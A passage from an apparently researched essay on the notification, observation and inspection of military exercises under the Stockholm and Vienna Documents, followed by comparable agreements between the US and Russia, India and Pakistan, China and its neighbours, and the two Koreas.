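| Exercises held by | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Warsaw Pact | 25 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
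| Neutral and non-aligned states | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All states | 48 | 39 | 27 | 10 |

Even the 1987 figure was far below what Western military experts had predicted. They told the Los Angeles Times to expect about 80 Warsaw Pact notices a year, including 10 to 15 for exercises large enough for observers. The Pact may have kept many exercises under the threshold, or the experts may have guessed badly. Inspectors found no sign of unannounced exercises, but they made so few visits that they could have missed some.

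Most notified exercises were also too small for compulsory observation. The British minister counted eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO exercises that were open to observers in 1987, roughly a third of the Pact's total and somewhat less than half of NATO's. The SIPRI yearbook's calendar for early 1988 lists a planned Soviet exercise of 14,000 troops in Byelorussia and another of 13,000 in the Kiev military district, neither of which required observers. The United States and Canada planned one of 66,200 in West Germany. The Soviet Union may have kept its exercises small to avoid observation, but each was built around one or two divisions, so their size may only reflect how the army normally trained.

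Where the observation rule applied, it changed what the Soviet Union had to do. In March 1988, 17,300 troops, nearly all of them Soviet, held an exercise in Czechoslovakia, and the host had to invite observers from every participating State. Nine years earlier, the Soviet Union had invited no observers to its manoeuvre in the same country.

Lundin watched several of the first observed exercises in West Germany. He recalls that under the old voluntary system, diplomats had joked that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed observers well and told them very little. Some of the Soviet and East German officers who now came had never been to a Western country or met Western soldiers. An East German colonel asked a soldier on a West German tank where he came from, and fell silent when the soldier answered "drüben" ("over there"), meaning East Germany. Western commanders were also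 uneasy, especially about observers at exercises that practised reinforcement.

Reports on compliance were positive throughout. Walther Stützle, SIPRI's director, wrote in SIPRI (1989) that states had kept the rules, including the one on short-notice inspection, much better than one might have expected. In October 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Document (Hansard 1989). Lachowski later found no major infringement before the end of the Cold War. Governments disagreed about questions such as how much a notice should contain or what observers could see, but settled them through consultation and practice.

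NATO governments had the means and the motive to find breaches, so their reports deserve some weight. But the years from 1987 to 1990 were an easy test. The Soviet leadership wanted better relations with the West, had forced its own military to accept the rules, and faced no crisis like the one in Poland that might have given it a reason to break them. The record shows that the procedures worked when governments wanted them to, but it offers little evidence about how a government planning to intimidate or attack a neighbour would have behaved.

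### Why large exercises became rare

States had announced 21 exercises for 1990, but cut back or cancelled 17 of them. Most of the reasons had little to do with the Document. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw half the Soviet tanks in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and by 1990 the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. Lachowski also lists changed strategies, smaller budgets and a much weaker sense of threat. Armies were turning to staff exercises with computer simulations, which put few soldiers in the field, and were paying more attention to the damage and disturbance that large manoeuvres caused.

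The rules may have had a small effect of their own. NATO's total fell by a third between 1987 and 1988, while the Pact's hardly changed and before the political upheaval. A commander could avoid the paperwork and the foreign visitors by keeping an exercise below 13,000 troops. In 1987 several states, including Switzerland, had used fewer troops than they had announced, which brought their exercises below the threshold. But exercise programmes vary from year to year for ordinary reasons, so a single drop is weak evidence.

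The count is also a weaker guide to the size of exercises than it seems. An exercise that shrank from 14,000 troops to 12,000 dropped out of the count, and other states lost their right to be told about it. By 1990 this was beginning to matter, because there were fewer and fewer of the very large exercises that the system was designed to reveal.

Inspection had meanwhile become useful to countries that had earlier promised not to inspect their allies. In November 1990 Hungary, speaking also for Czechoslovakia and Poland, declared that each of the three had the right to inspect any other participating State. Soviet troops were still stationed in all three countries.

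## The Vienna Document and how its thresholds work, 1990 to 2011

In the same month, November 1990, the 34 states then in the CSCE adopted the *Vienna Document 1990 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), which kept most of the Stockholm rules and added to them. The most important addition was a yearly exchange of data on the size and location of each state's forces, which NATO had failed to get at Stockholm. Under the Stockholm rules, governments learned about a neighbour's army mainly when it went on exercise. With the new data, they could also see how it was organised for the rest of the year and compare an exercise with that.

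The states rewrote the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Each version replaced the one before and repeated most of its text.

| Version | Notice required from | Observers required from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | Yearly data on forces, visits to check the data, 48-hour explanations of unusual activity |
| 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Limits on the number of large exercises, voluntary visits to areas of concern |
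| 1994 | As in 1992, or 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns | As in 1992, or 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns | Exchange of defence plans, inspections without stated reasons |
| 1999 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Tighter limit on the very largest exercises, encouragement of regional agreements |
| 2011 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Updated procedures |

After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, the number of participating States grew, reaching 55 by 1999. The zone of application, which had run from the Atlantic to the Urals, expanded to include Central Asia.

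The 1994 changes mattered in practice. Under the 1992 rules, a state could have exercised two artillery brigades with 6,000 troops and 250 guns without telling anyone. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1994) required it to give notice of such an exercise and invite observers. The states also dropped the rule that a request for inspection must give reasons, so a government could send a team without first suggesting that its neighbour had broken the rules.

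The states adopted the next version at a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, then failed to agree on another for more than a decade. An announcement on the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, which took effect on 1 December 2011, called the new text a strong political signal and the end of an 11-year deadlock. It may have had some value as a signal, but it left every threshold where the states had set it in 1992 or 1994.

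### Data on forces and the visits that check it

By 15 December each year, every state sends all the others a description of its land and air forces in the zone as they will stand on 1 January. The description covers land forces down to the brigade or regiment, which usually has a few thousand soldiers. The state gives each unit's name, the headquarters above it, its normal peacetime location and its authorised strength. It also lists the unit's tanks, helicopters, armoured combat vehicles, heavy guns and several other types of equipment. When a state brings in a new type of weapon, it supplies photographs and technical details. Under the 1994 version, these include the width of a new tank's tracks and whether the tank can float.

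The yearly data make a notice of an exercise easier to check. Since 1990, a notice has had to name the brigades and regiments taking part. If it names three brigades and gives a total of 9,500 troops, but the yearly data list 14,000 for the same brigades, other governments can ask whether a third of the soldiers are staying at home. If a state gives no notice, an intelligence service that identifies several of its regiments in the field can add up their declared strengths and estimate whether the state should have announced the activity.

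States must also report large call-ups of troops, which the Helsinki rules did not cover. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) requires a state to report any plan to raise an active combat unit by more than 1,000 troops above its declared strength for more than 21 days. For a larger formation, such as a division, the threshold is 3,000. The state must also report plans to fill a reserve unit, one that normally has at most 15% of its combat strength, with more than 2,000 troops for more than 21 days. If the plan was not ready for the December exchange, the state must report it 42 days before the increase, or by the time it takes effect if the troops had no warning.

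Other states can check the data through evaluation visits. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units, or part of 60, that it reports, up to a maximum of 15. No state may use more than a fifth of another's quota, though each is allowed at least one visit until the quota is filled. A state with 70 units must therefore accept up to two visits a year, each from a different state. A state with 900 units must accept up to 15, of which any one state can make up to three.

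Five to seven days before the visit, the visiting state names the unit it wants to see. A team of up to three people spends at most 12 hours there on a single working day. The commander or a deputy briefs them on the unit's personnel and main equipment, and they see both in their normal locations. Escorts stay with the team throughout and can keep it away from sensitive points. The visitors must send a report to all participating states within 14 days.

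Five days is long enough for a commander to hide surplus equipment, so a visit is better evidence that a unit has what the state declared than that it has nothing more. If evaluators visit 15 of a large army's 900 units in a year, they leave more than 98% unchecked that year, although the state doesn't know in advance which units they will choose.

A request to visit a unit can reveal something even when the unit is away, because the host must tell all participating States why it has left and how long it will be gone. If the host does not offer to take the visitors to the troops, they may go to the empty barracks. During a military build-up, a government could force an explanation of a regiment's absence by asking to visit it. A host can avoid this to some extent by declaring a unit unavailable even though it is at home, but only five times a year and for no more than 30 days in total.

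The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed two days after the first Vienna Document was adopted, capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Vienna Document sets no limits on weapons holdings. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 added unarmed observation flights. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes the three agreements as complementary and mutually reinforcing. Together they made each agreement less dependent on its own inspectors, but losing either treaty would leave states more reliant on the Vienna Document's small quotas.

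### The current thresholds

A state must give notice 42 days before an exercise if any one of the following counts reaches the level in the middle column. If any count reaches the level in the right-hand column, it must also invite observers from all other participating States.

| | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
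| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The notification and observation thresholds are the same for armoured combat vehicles and guns, but for troops the observation threshold is higher. An exercise with 9,000 troops therefore requires notice but not observers, unless it also includes enough equipment, such as 250 guns, to require them. This gives an army that wants to avoid foreign observers more room to add soldiers than artillery.

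The troop count includes support troops and is the highest number taking part "at any time during the activity". If 8,000 soldiers go home before another 8,000 arrive, the count is 8,000. A state can hold a purely naval or air exercise of any size without announcing it, but if planners expect 200 or more sorties in support of a notifiable land exercise, the notice must include the air forces. Missiles and drones are not counted.

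The same thresholds for notice apply when troops move into the zone from outside, or move within it to a point of concentration, even if they will gather there without exercising. On paper, at least, a government can no longer assemble a large force near a border and leave it there without giving notice, as it could under the Helsinki rules.

The state hosting an exercise gives the notice, even if none of its own soldiers take part. A visiting state must also give notice if its own contribution reaches a threshold. If 6,000 American and 5,000 Polish troops exercised together in Poland, Poland would have to announce the exercise and the United States would not. The Stockholm exception for exercises that begin without warning to the troops still applies.

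### What makes it one exercise

The numerical thresholds apply only if several other conditions are met. The activity must take place "in the field" and be "conducted as a single activity". The land forces must be under "a single operational command" and form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, which need not belong to the same division. These conditions determine which soldiers a state must count together.

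The phrase "in the field" excludes staff exercises, in which commanders and their headquarters fight a simulated war while most of the troops remain in barracks. The rule is less clear when some units are on the training ground and others join them by computer link. A 2022 US Joint Staff instruction excludes troops who exercise from their garrisons. This is a sensible reading, since soldiers in barracks are no closer to the border than on any other day. But it also means that a government can report many more participants in a press release than count under the Vienna Document, without breaching it.

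The phrase "single activity" means that exercises are not counted together merely because they happen at about the same time. Most armies train in the same seasons and often on neighbouring ranges. If states had to add all this training together, a large army might be over the threshold for months, and its neighbours would learn little from the notices. But the text does not define the phrase, so two exercises with a common scenario, one beginning as the other ends, might be a single activity or two. The Joint Staff's instruction treats the exercises in a series separately, so the United States would compare each one with the thresholds on its own. Governments with something to hide have reason to count this narrowly, and so do armies that only want to avoid unnecessary paperwork.

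"Single operational command" is the hardest condition for outsiders to check, although it looks more precise because a headquarters either directs both forces or doesn't. Satellite images can show how many tanks are in a training area but not who commands them. Intercepted radio traffic may show that two divisions take orders from the same place, but few governments can collect it, and those that can may not want to reveal how they know.

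The requirement for a division or two brigades excludes unrelated small units sharing a range. It usually makes little difference, because 9,000 troops will nearly always include at least two brigades. On a literal reading, however, a force made up of many separate battalions could fall outside the rule even if it had more than 9,000 troops. A government that relied on this reading would follow the wording of the commitment but ignore its purpose.

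### An exercise of 16,000 troops

Suppose a state plans to put 16,000 troops into two neighbouring training areas on 15 September. The force consists of four brigades and their support units, with 280 tanks, 600 armoured combat vehicles and 200 guns.

In the first version of the plan, one headquarters commands all four brigades. Because more than two brigades are in the field for a single activity, the state adds their troops and equipment together. The total of 16,000 troops is well over the 9,000 that require notice. The tanks alone would also require notice, as would the armoured vehicles, but the guns would not. The state should have listed the exercise in the calendar it sent out by 15 November of the year before, and it must send a full notice by 4 August. It must also invite observers, because there are more than 13,000 troops and more than 500 armoured vehicles. If each of the other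 states sends two observers, there could be more than a hundred.

In the second version, the same soldiers are on the same ground on the same days, but the state holds two exercises under two commands. Each has two brigades, 8,000 troops, 140 tanks, 300 armoured combat vehicles and 100 guns. None of these figures reaches a threshold, so the state need not list either exercise in its calendar, give notice of it or invite observers.

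The table adds two ways of arranging the same 16,000 troops. It assumes that the state divides the equipment so that the tanks, vehicles and guns do not cross a threshold on their own.

| Arrangement | Troops counted | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exercise under one command | 16,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two exercises under two commands, evenly divided | 8,000 and 8,000 | No | No |
| Two exercises under two commands, unevenly divided | 10,000 and 6,000 | First exercise only | No |
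| One exercise, with half the troops in garrison (US reading) | 8,000 | No | No |

The second arrangement may be honest. Two divisional commanders may have planned their training separately and booked neighbouring ranges for the same fortnight. But if a higher headquarters directs both divisions, the state is holding one exercise and has broken its commitment. Compliance therefore depends on who gives the orders, which only the state holding the exercises is sure to know.

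In the uneven arrangement, the state could accurately announce the exercise with 10,000 troops and leave out the 6,000 next to them. A notice must describe how an exercise relates to other notifiable activities, but the second exercise is not notifiable.

A suspicious neighbour can still demand an inspection, and one team could cover both training areas. Inspectors could count the troops and ask commanders in both places about their orders. But the inspecting state would have to decide where to look without a calendar or notice. The threshold is most helpful to governments that can't watch their neighbours by other means, which are also the ones a divided exercise is most likely to deceive.

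### Limits on large exercises

At Stockholm the states had agreed only to announce very large exercises one or two years ahead. In 1992 they also limited how many each state could hold. The 1999 Vienna Document counts an exercise as large if it exceeds any one of the figures in a table row.

| Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Guns | Limit for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 900 | One in three calendar years |
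| More than 25,000 | 400 | 800 | 400 | Three a year, counted among the six below |
| More than 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 300 | Six a year, and three at the same time |

States must also announce an exercise in the top row two years ahead, which the Stockholm rules required only for exercises above 75,000 troops. Before 1999, a state could hold only one top-row exercise every two years, and the limits applied only to troops and tanks.

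These are the strictest constraining provisions in the European rules, but they still permit a great deal of military activity. A state could have three exercises of 40,000 troops under way at once, or 120,000 soldiers, without using its allowance for exercises above 40,000. Over a year it could add three more of 25,000, for a total of 195,000. The rules do not cap the size of the one exercise above 40,000 that it may hold every three years. Nor do they limit the number of exercises with fewer than 13,000 troops, provided these also stay below the equipment thresholds.

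The limits would have restricted the armies of the 1980s. NATO's 1987 field exercise of 78,000 troops would still have been possible, but a state that carried it out could not have held another above 40,000 until 1990. By March 1992, when the rule appeared, hardly any state wanted to hold exercises that large. States had mostly agreed to give up exercises they no longer held, which probably explains why their armed forces accepted the rule.

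The limits still have some use. A government that later wanted to return to frequent exercises on a Cold War scale would have to announce them far ahead, break a clear rule, or keep them out of the count. Dividing an exercise would again help keep it out of the count. In the invented example, putting 16,000 troops under one command uses up one of the state's six permitted exercises for the year, while splitting them between two commands uses up none.

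### Asking for an explanation

The thresholds cannot cover everything that might alarm a neighbour, so in 1990 the states added a procedure for asking about unusual military activity. Diplomats often call such a demand a Chapter III request, after the procedure's place in the 1999 version. It applies to militarily significant activity that is "unusual and unscheduled" and takes place outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. No number of troops defines what is significant, so a government can ask about 5,000 soldiers near its border, or about two exercises it suspects are really one.

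The procedure has four steps:

1. The worried state sends a request that gives the cause of its concern and, as far as possible, the type and place of the activity.
2. The other state replies within 48 hours. All participating States receive both the request and the reply.
3. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can ask for a meeting between the two, which must take place within another 48 hours. Either side may invite other interested states.
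4. Either state, or both, can then ask for a meeting of all participating States, again within 48 hours. This meeting may recommend ways to stabilise the situation and halt the activity.

If states take the full time allowed at each step, six days pass between the request and the meeting of all states. This is fast for diplomacy but slow if an army is already in position. An inspection team can arrive much sooner, so a state that fears an attack would do better to request an inspection at the same time.

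The states strengthened the procedure between 1990 and 1999. Under the 1990 text, the responding state had to give information that might help to clarify the activity. By 1999 it had to explain the activity and "dispel the concern". The two governments originally wrote their own reports of their meeting, jointly or separately. Under the 1999 text, the OSCE's Chairman-in-Office (the foreign minister of the country leading the organisation that year) or a representative chairs the meeting and writes the report, which matters when the two sides disagree about what was said. The responding state also gained the right to call a meeting of all participating states, which is useful to a government that thinks a neighbour is raising the alarm for political reasons.

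The procedure cannot force a state to stop its military activity. The final meeting can only recommend, and because the OSCE decides by consensus, the state whose troops caused the concern can block even a recommendation. The text sets no penalty for a late or empty reply, and an unsatisfactory answer gives the other side no extra right to inspect.

The main benefit is that a government has to put its explanation on record before more than fifty others, which can compare it with what they see, as they can with a notice. A false answer may still gain the government a few days. A failure to answer is also informative, and is easier to interpret than a missing notice. A state may omit a notice because its exercise was too small or because it counted the troops differently. Neither reason excuses it from answering a direct question about troops it agrees are there, though it can still claim that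 nothing unusual is happening.

Paragraph 18 also encourages states to host visits to places where there may be cause for concern, and to invite the states that are concerned. The host decides the number of visitors and the arrangements, but should consider what an effective visit requires and which route the visitors want. It pays their costs inside the country. Afterwards, the host and visitors can circulate comments to all the other states, together or separately.

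These visits suit a government that has nothing to hide and wants to reduce tension quickly, since they use up no quota and require no accusation. They are weaker evidence than an inspection because the host chooses when and where the visitors go. A state preparing an attack can ignore the paragraph without breaking any commitment, or arrange a tour of a quiet part of the front. However, an invitation does not affect the procedure for requesting an explanation, so a host that offers a tour must still answer any such request.

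### Smaller armies under fixed thresholds

The 1986 threshold of 13,000 troops was roughly the size of a division, the unit the two alliances expected to fight with. Lowering it to 9,000 in 1992 extended it to exercises by two brigades near full strength and their supporting units. But the cut was only about 31%, and armies were shrinking at the same time, partly because the CFE treaty required large reductions in equipment.

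A lower threshold can cover fewer exercises if the exercises have also shrunk. Suppose an army holds ten in a year, with 24,000, 18,000, 15,000, 14,000, 12,000, 10,000, 8,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 troops. At a threshold of 13,000, it must announce four of them. Now suppose every exercise shrinks by half. The two largest have 12,000 and 9,000 troops, and none reaches the old threshold. At the new threshold of 9,000, the army must announce two. To cover the same four exercises, the states would have had to lower the threshold to 7,000.

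The short list of notified exercises in the 1990s was partly good news. The Vienna Document was designed to reveal forces big enough to start a major war in Europe, and such forces were rarely in the field. If an army that once practised with 24,000 troops now practises with 12,000, its neighbours have less to fear from a surprise attack and may need fewer notices.

The argument is weaker for small countries beside large ones. The thresholds are the same for everyone, but the danger depends on how the force compares with the army facing it. The threshold of 9,000 troops is 3% of an army of 300,000 but 30% of an army of 30,000, so the smaller army may never hold a notifiable exercise unless allies join in. Its larger neighbour can keep 8,500 troops near the border without giving notice, as long as it stays within the equipment limits, even if the small country has only 6,000 soldiers on its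 side.

Fewer notifiable exercises also meant fewer chances to observe one and fewer entries in the annual calendars, so neighbours had less to compare with later activity. This made it harder to tell whether an army had stopped holding large exercises, was holding them just under the thresholds, or was dividing them into smaller ones. Evaluation visits fill some of this gap, but visitors learn much less about how an army plans to fight from a unit in barracks than from the same unit on manoeuvre.

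The states recognised the problem but did not change the main thresholds. The Vienna Document 1999 encourages them to invite observers, especially from neighbouring countries, to exercises large enough to require notice but too small to require observation. Each state should also make every effort, once in five years, to let all the others visit a military facility or formation, or watch an activity below the observation threshold. A new chapter encourages neighbours to agree on their own rules, such as lower thresholds and additional inspections near borders.

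Regional agreements let two neighbours choose thresholds that fit their own armies and the ground between them, but both governments have to want one. A country that feels threatened by a much larger neighbour has the most to gain from a threshold of, say, 3,000 troops along their border. It has little to offer in return, since its own exercises may not worry the other side.

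## Exercise notification outside Europe, 1988 to 2026

Outside Europe, governments have mostly agreed to give notice of exercises to one neighbour or rival at a time, and chosen thresholds to suit their own armies and borders. Some of these agreements have survived wars and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Others broke down within a few years or did little good in the crisis that mattered most.

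### Missile launches and bomber exercises

For its first few minutes, an intercontinental missile test looks much like the start of a nuclear attack. The other side's satellites detect the launch almost at once, and its leaders may have less than half an hour to decide what to do. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the United States and the Soviet Union had dealt with this danger piecemeal. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce only launches that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. A 1972 agreement required them to warn ships and aircraft away from an area of sea, but did not require them to identify the hazard. Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982, during strategic arms talks. Those talks were still unfinished in May 1988, when the United States suggested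 a separate agreement, which the two foreign ministers signed on 31 May.

Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. If the United States plans a test for 10 March, it must send the notice by 9 March, and the notice remains valid through 13 March. It need not send another if it cancels the launch or postpones it to a later date in that period.

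Because the rule covers every launch, a government cannot evade it by dividing a large event into small ones. The notice also gives away very little. For a submarine launch, a government need only name a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea, which does not reveal the submarine's position, and it can make the stated impact area as large as it likes. The other side would have learned most of the rest from its own satellites and radars a day later. The agreement provides for no inspectors and hardly needs them, since the other side would see an unannounced launch.

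Advance notice works only if it reaches the people monitoring for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea.

The companion agreement on exercises requires much less. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's text of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, signed in September 1989, each side gives 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year in which heavy bombers take part. A government that holds more than one such exercise can apparently choose which to announce, and it need not give notice of exercises without heavy bombers. The notice does not have to state the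 exercise's size, place or purpose.

Russia kept sending launch notices after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Pentagon confirmed receiving notice of Russia's nuclear exercise that October. In February 2023, when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, its foreign ministry said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement covers only strategic missiles.

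New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). That day TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried an appeal by the military analyst Igor Korotchenko for Russia and the United States to keep exchanging notices of ICBM launches (*Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*). Korotchenko described the exchange as a practice under New START, but the 1988 agreement also requires it. That agreement has no end date, and either party must give 12 months' written notice to withdraw. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, published in May 2026 by Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, described the notices as continuing. This is reasonable evidence, though neither government seems to have published figures since New START expired. There is even less public information about whether the yearly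 exercise notices continue.

Russia has been less willing to keep giving notice when others do not. For years it voluntarily announced missile tests and satellite launches to a wider group of states, but it stopped in about 2008 because the United States and others were not doing the same. A diplomat told The Moscow Times in 2010 that Russia would probably resume, now that the United States had agreed to announce most of its own launches.

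### Brasstacks and the India-Pakistan agreement of 1991

In the winter of 1986-87 the Indian army held Brasstacks, an exercise in the Rajasthan desert near Pakistan. Estimates of its size vary widely, but many put it at around 250,000 troops, ten times the notification threshold in the Helsinki Final Act. India told Pakistan little about it. Pakistani commanders feared that it might turn into an invasion, so they kept their troops in the field after their own winter exercises ended. In January they moved armoured forces opposite the Indian state of Punjab. India was fighting a Sikh insurgency there and feared that Pakistan meant to cut the state off, so it flew in reinforcements and moved troops to the border.

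Talks in Delhi ended the crisis in early February. The Los Angeles Times reported in *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* that the two governments agreed to withdraw within 15 days from the corridor between the Ravi and Chenab rivers. They also promised to remove mines, deactivate temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies. The usual view is that neither government wanted to fight, though some writers have since argued that senior Indian officers hoped Brasstacks would provoke a war. If they did, a notice would have concealed their purpose.

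In April 1991 the two countries agreed on advance notice of exercises and troop movements. The agreement measures exercises by formation instead of number of soldiers, and requires 15 days' notice for a division, 30 for a corps and 60 for anything larger. A notice covers the type and level of the exercise, its general area and length, and the formations taking part. The two sides also agreed to avoid large exercises near the border and, if they do hold one there, not to point the main force at the other country. Either side can ask for an explanation but can't demand an inspection, and the two armies' operations directors have a telephone hotline.

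India and Pakistan have had several serious crises since then. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the line dividing Kashmir. India openly mobilised hundreds of thousands of troops in 2001 and 2002 to put pressure on Pakistan, and in May 2025 the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. None of these crises began with an exercise mistaken for an attack, so the agreement may have done the limited job the two governments designed it to do. Nuclear weapons and better intelligence may also explain why nothing like Brasstacks has happened again.

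The two armies had accepted limited restraints of this kind before. CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare, reports in *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025) that both air forces stayed out of the 1965 fighting in Kutch under an informal understanding, and that both sides avoided each other's population centres, dams and irrigation works in the 1971 war.

In 2005 India and Pakistan added notice of ballistic missile tests. Each side gives at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window, according to *Agreement on Pre-notification of the 'Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles'*, a page from the Indian coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party leaves, and that it did not cover two air defence missiles India tested around the time of the signing.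 It does not cover cruise missiles either, and an agreement about planned tests could not have helped when India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in March 2022.

### China's agreement with Russia and Central Asia

In Shanghai in April 1996, China signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan covering a zone that reaches 100 kilometres on either side of their border. The full text is in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996* (1996), and much of it follows the Vienna Document. The parties exchange data on their forces by 15 December each year. The thresholds of 9,000 troops or 250 tanks for notice, and 13,000 troops or 300 tanks for observers, match those in the 1992 Vienna Document, but the Shanghai agreement makes notice and observation of exercises voluntary at those levels. Notice is mandatory only above 25,000 troops, and then only 10 days in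 advance. The host's duty to invite observers without asking for the same in return starts at 35,000 troops.

The limits on exercises are stricter. On the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border, where both countries kept large armies, no exercise in the zone may exceed 40,000 troops, and each side may hold only one a year above 25,000. Everywhere else the limit is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks. An exercise on the Central Asian border would therefore exceed the limit long before it was large enough to require notice. No more than one regiment may take part in live firing within 15 kilometres of the border.

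The parties also have to give notice when 9,000 or more troops, or 250 tanks, temporarily enter the zone from outside, whatever the purpose. A government can ask for an explanation of anything unclear, and the other government must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency.

A second agreement, in 1997, reduced forces near the border and provided for inspections. These were still taking place in August 2017, when China and a joint team from the other four states inspected each other's border forces, according to a report from the Chinese army's newspaper in China Daily (2017). An official newspaper would be unlikely to report disputes about the results, but the report is good evidence that the inspections took place.

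### China, India and the troops of 2020

China made a similar but much more limited agreement with India in November 1996. The Line of Actual Control separates the land each country holds, but they do not agree where it runs. The negotiators recognised that some provisions would not work fully until the two countries agreed on the line.

India and China set out the procedures in their *Protocol on Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures* (2005). They should avoid exercises of more than a division, or about 15,000 troops, "in close proximity" to the line. A side that exercises with more than a brigade group, about 5,000 troops, must give 15 days' notice at a flag meeting, where local commanders meet at the border. The other side can obtain clarification within 15 days, so an Indian commander who spotted an unannounced force could wait much longer than the 48 hours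 the Vienna Document allows for an answer about unusual activity. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cooperative Monitoring for Confidence-Building*, an American study, described ways the two countries could jointly monitor their 1993 and 1996 agreements, but the protocol does not provide for joint monitoring, observers or inspectors.

In May 2020 large numbers of Chinese troops moved up to the line in eastern Ladakh. Indian newspapers, citing military and government officials, reported that many of them had been on a regular exercise on the plateau behind the line before turning towards India. On 15 June troops from the two sides fought in the Galwan Valley with fists, sticks and rocks. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that 20 Indian soldiers died and 76 were injured. China later acknowledged four deaths.

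The buildup and the deaths are well established. India's foreign ministry said in June that China had been massing troops and weapons since early May, contrary to the two countries' agreements. The story about the exercise is plausible, because Chinese forces train in the region every year, but it rests largely on unnamed Indian officials. Neither government appears to have published a list of the units, the plan of the exercise or any notice that China gave, so it is unclear whether Chinese leaders used the exercise as cover from the start or decided to act later, when troops were already nearby.

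Even if the reports are right, China may not have broken the notice rule. The protocol does not define "close proximity", and an exercise 150 kilometres from the line might not count. The march from there to the line was not an exercise, so the rule would not cover it either. Under the Shanghai agreement, China would have had to give Russia 10 days' notice if 9,000 of the same troops had entered the border zone, but it had made no such promise to India.

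The 1996 agreement's ban on firing guns or setting off explosives within two kilometres of the line did affect the fighting, and Liu attributes the absence of gunfire in June to it. By September both governments were accusing each other of firing shots, the first there in decades.

### The Korean agreement of 2018

The two Koreas tried restrictions instead of notice. Under the Comprehensive Military Agreement of 19 September 2018, they stopped artillery drills and field exercises by regiments or larger units within five kilometres of the Military Demarcation Line, the armistice line between them. They also stopped live firing in large areas of sea off both coasts and set up no-fly zones along the land border. They were to discuss large exercises outside these areas in a joint military committee, which they never set up. The agreement did not restrict the large exercises that the United States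 and South Korea held further south, which North Korea had long denounced as rehearsals for invasion.

The agreement worked quite well at first. Each side demolished or disarmed 11 guard posts and let the other's soldiers check the work. At sea, they covered gun barrels and closed the gun ports of coastal artillery (The Standard, *South Korea to restore pact curbing military activity on North Korean border*). But the nuclear weapons talks that had made the agreement possible collapsed in 2019, and South Korea's defence ministry had counted 17 North Korean violations by the end of 2022.

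In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, and South Korea responded by suspending the no-fly clause so that it could resume surveillance flights near the border. North Korea abandoned the whole agreement within a day (Asia News Network, *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*). In June 2024, after North Korea sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border, South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement and resumed live-fire drills on its western islands. Marines there fired about 200 rounds in September 2026, in the third such drill of the year (The Korea Herald, *Marine Corps stages regular live-fire drills on western border islands*, 2026).

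President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, promised that August to restore the agreement step by step. A month later the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, hoped to do so within the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chung Dongyoung*. In February 2026 the government proposed restoring the no-fly zone first, but American forces in Korea did not consent, according to Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026). By May the government had taken no concrete steps, which Asia Business Daily attributed mainly to North Korea's policy of treating the South as a separate, hostile state.

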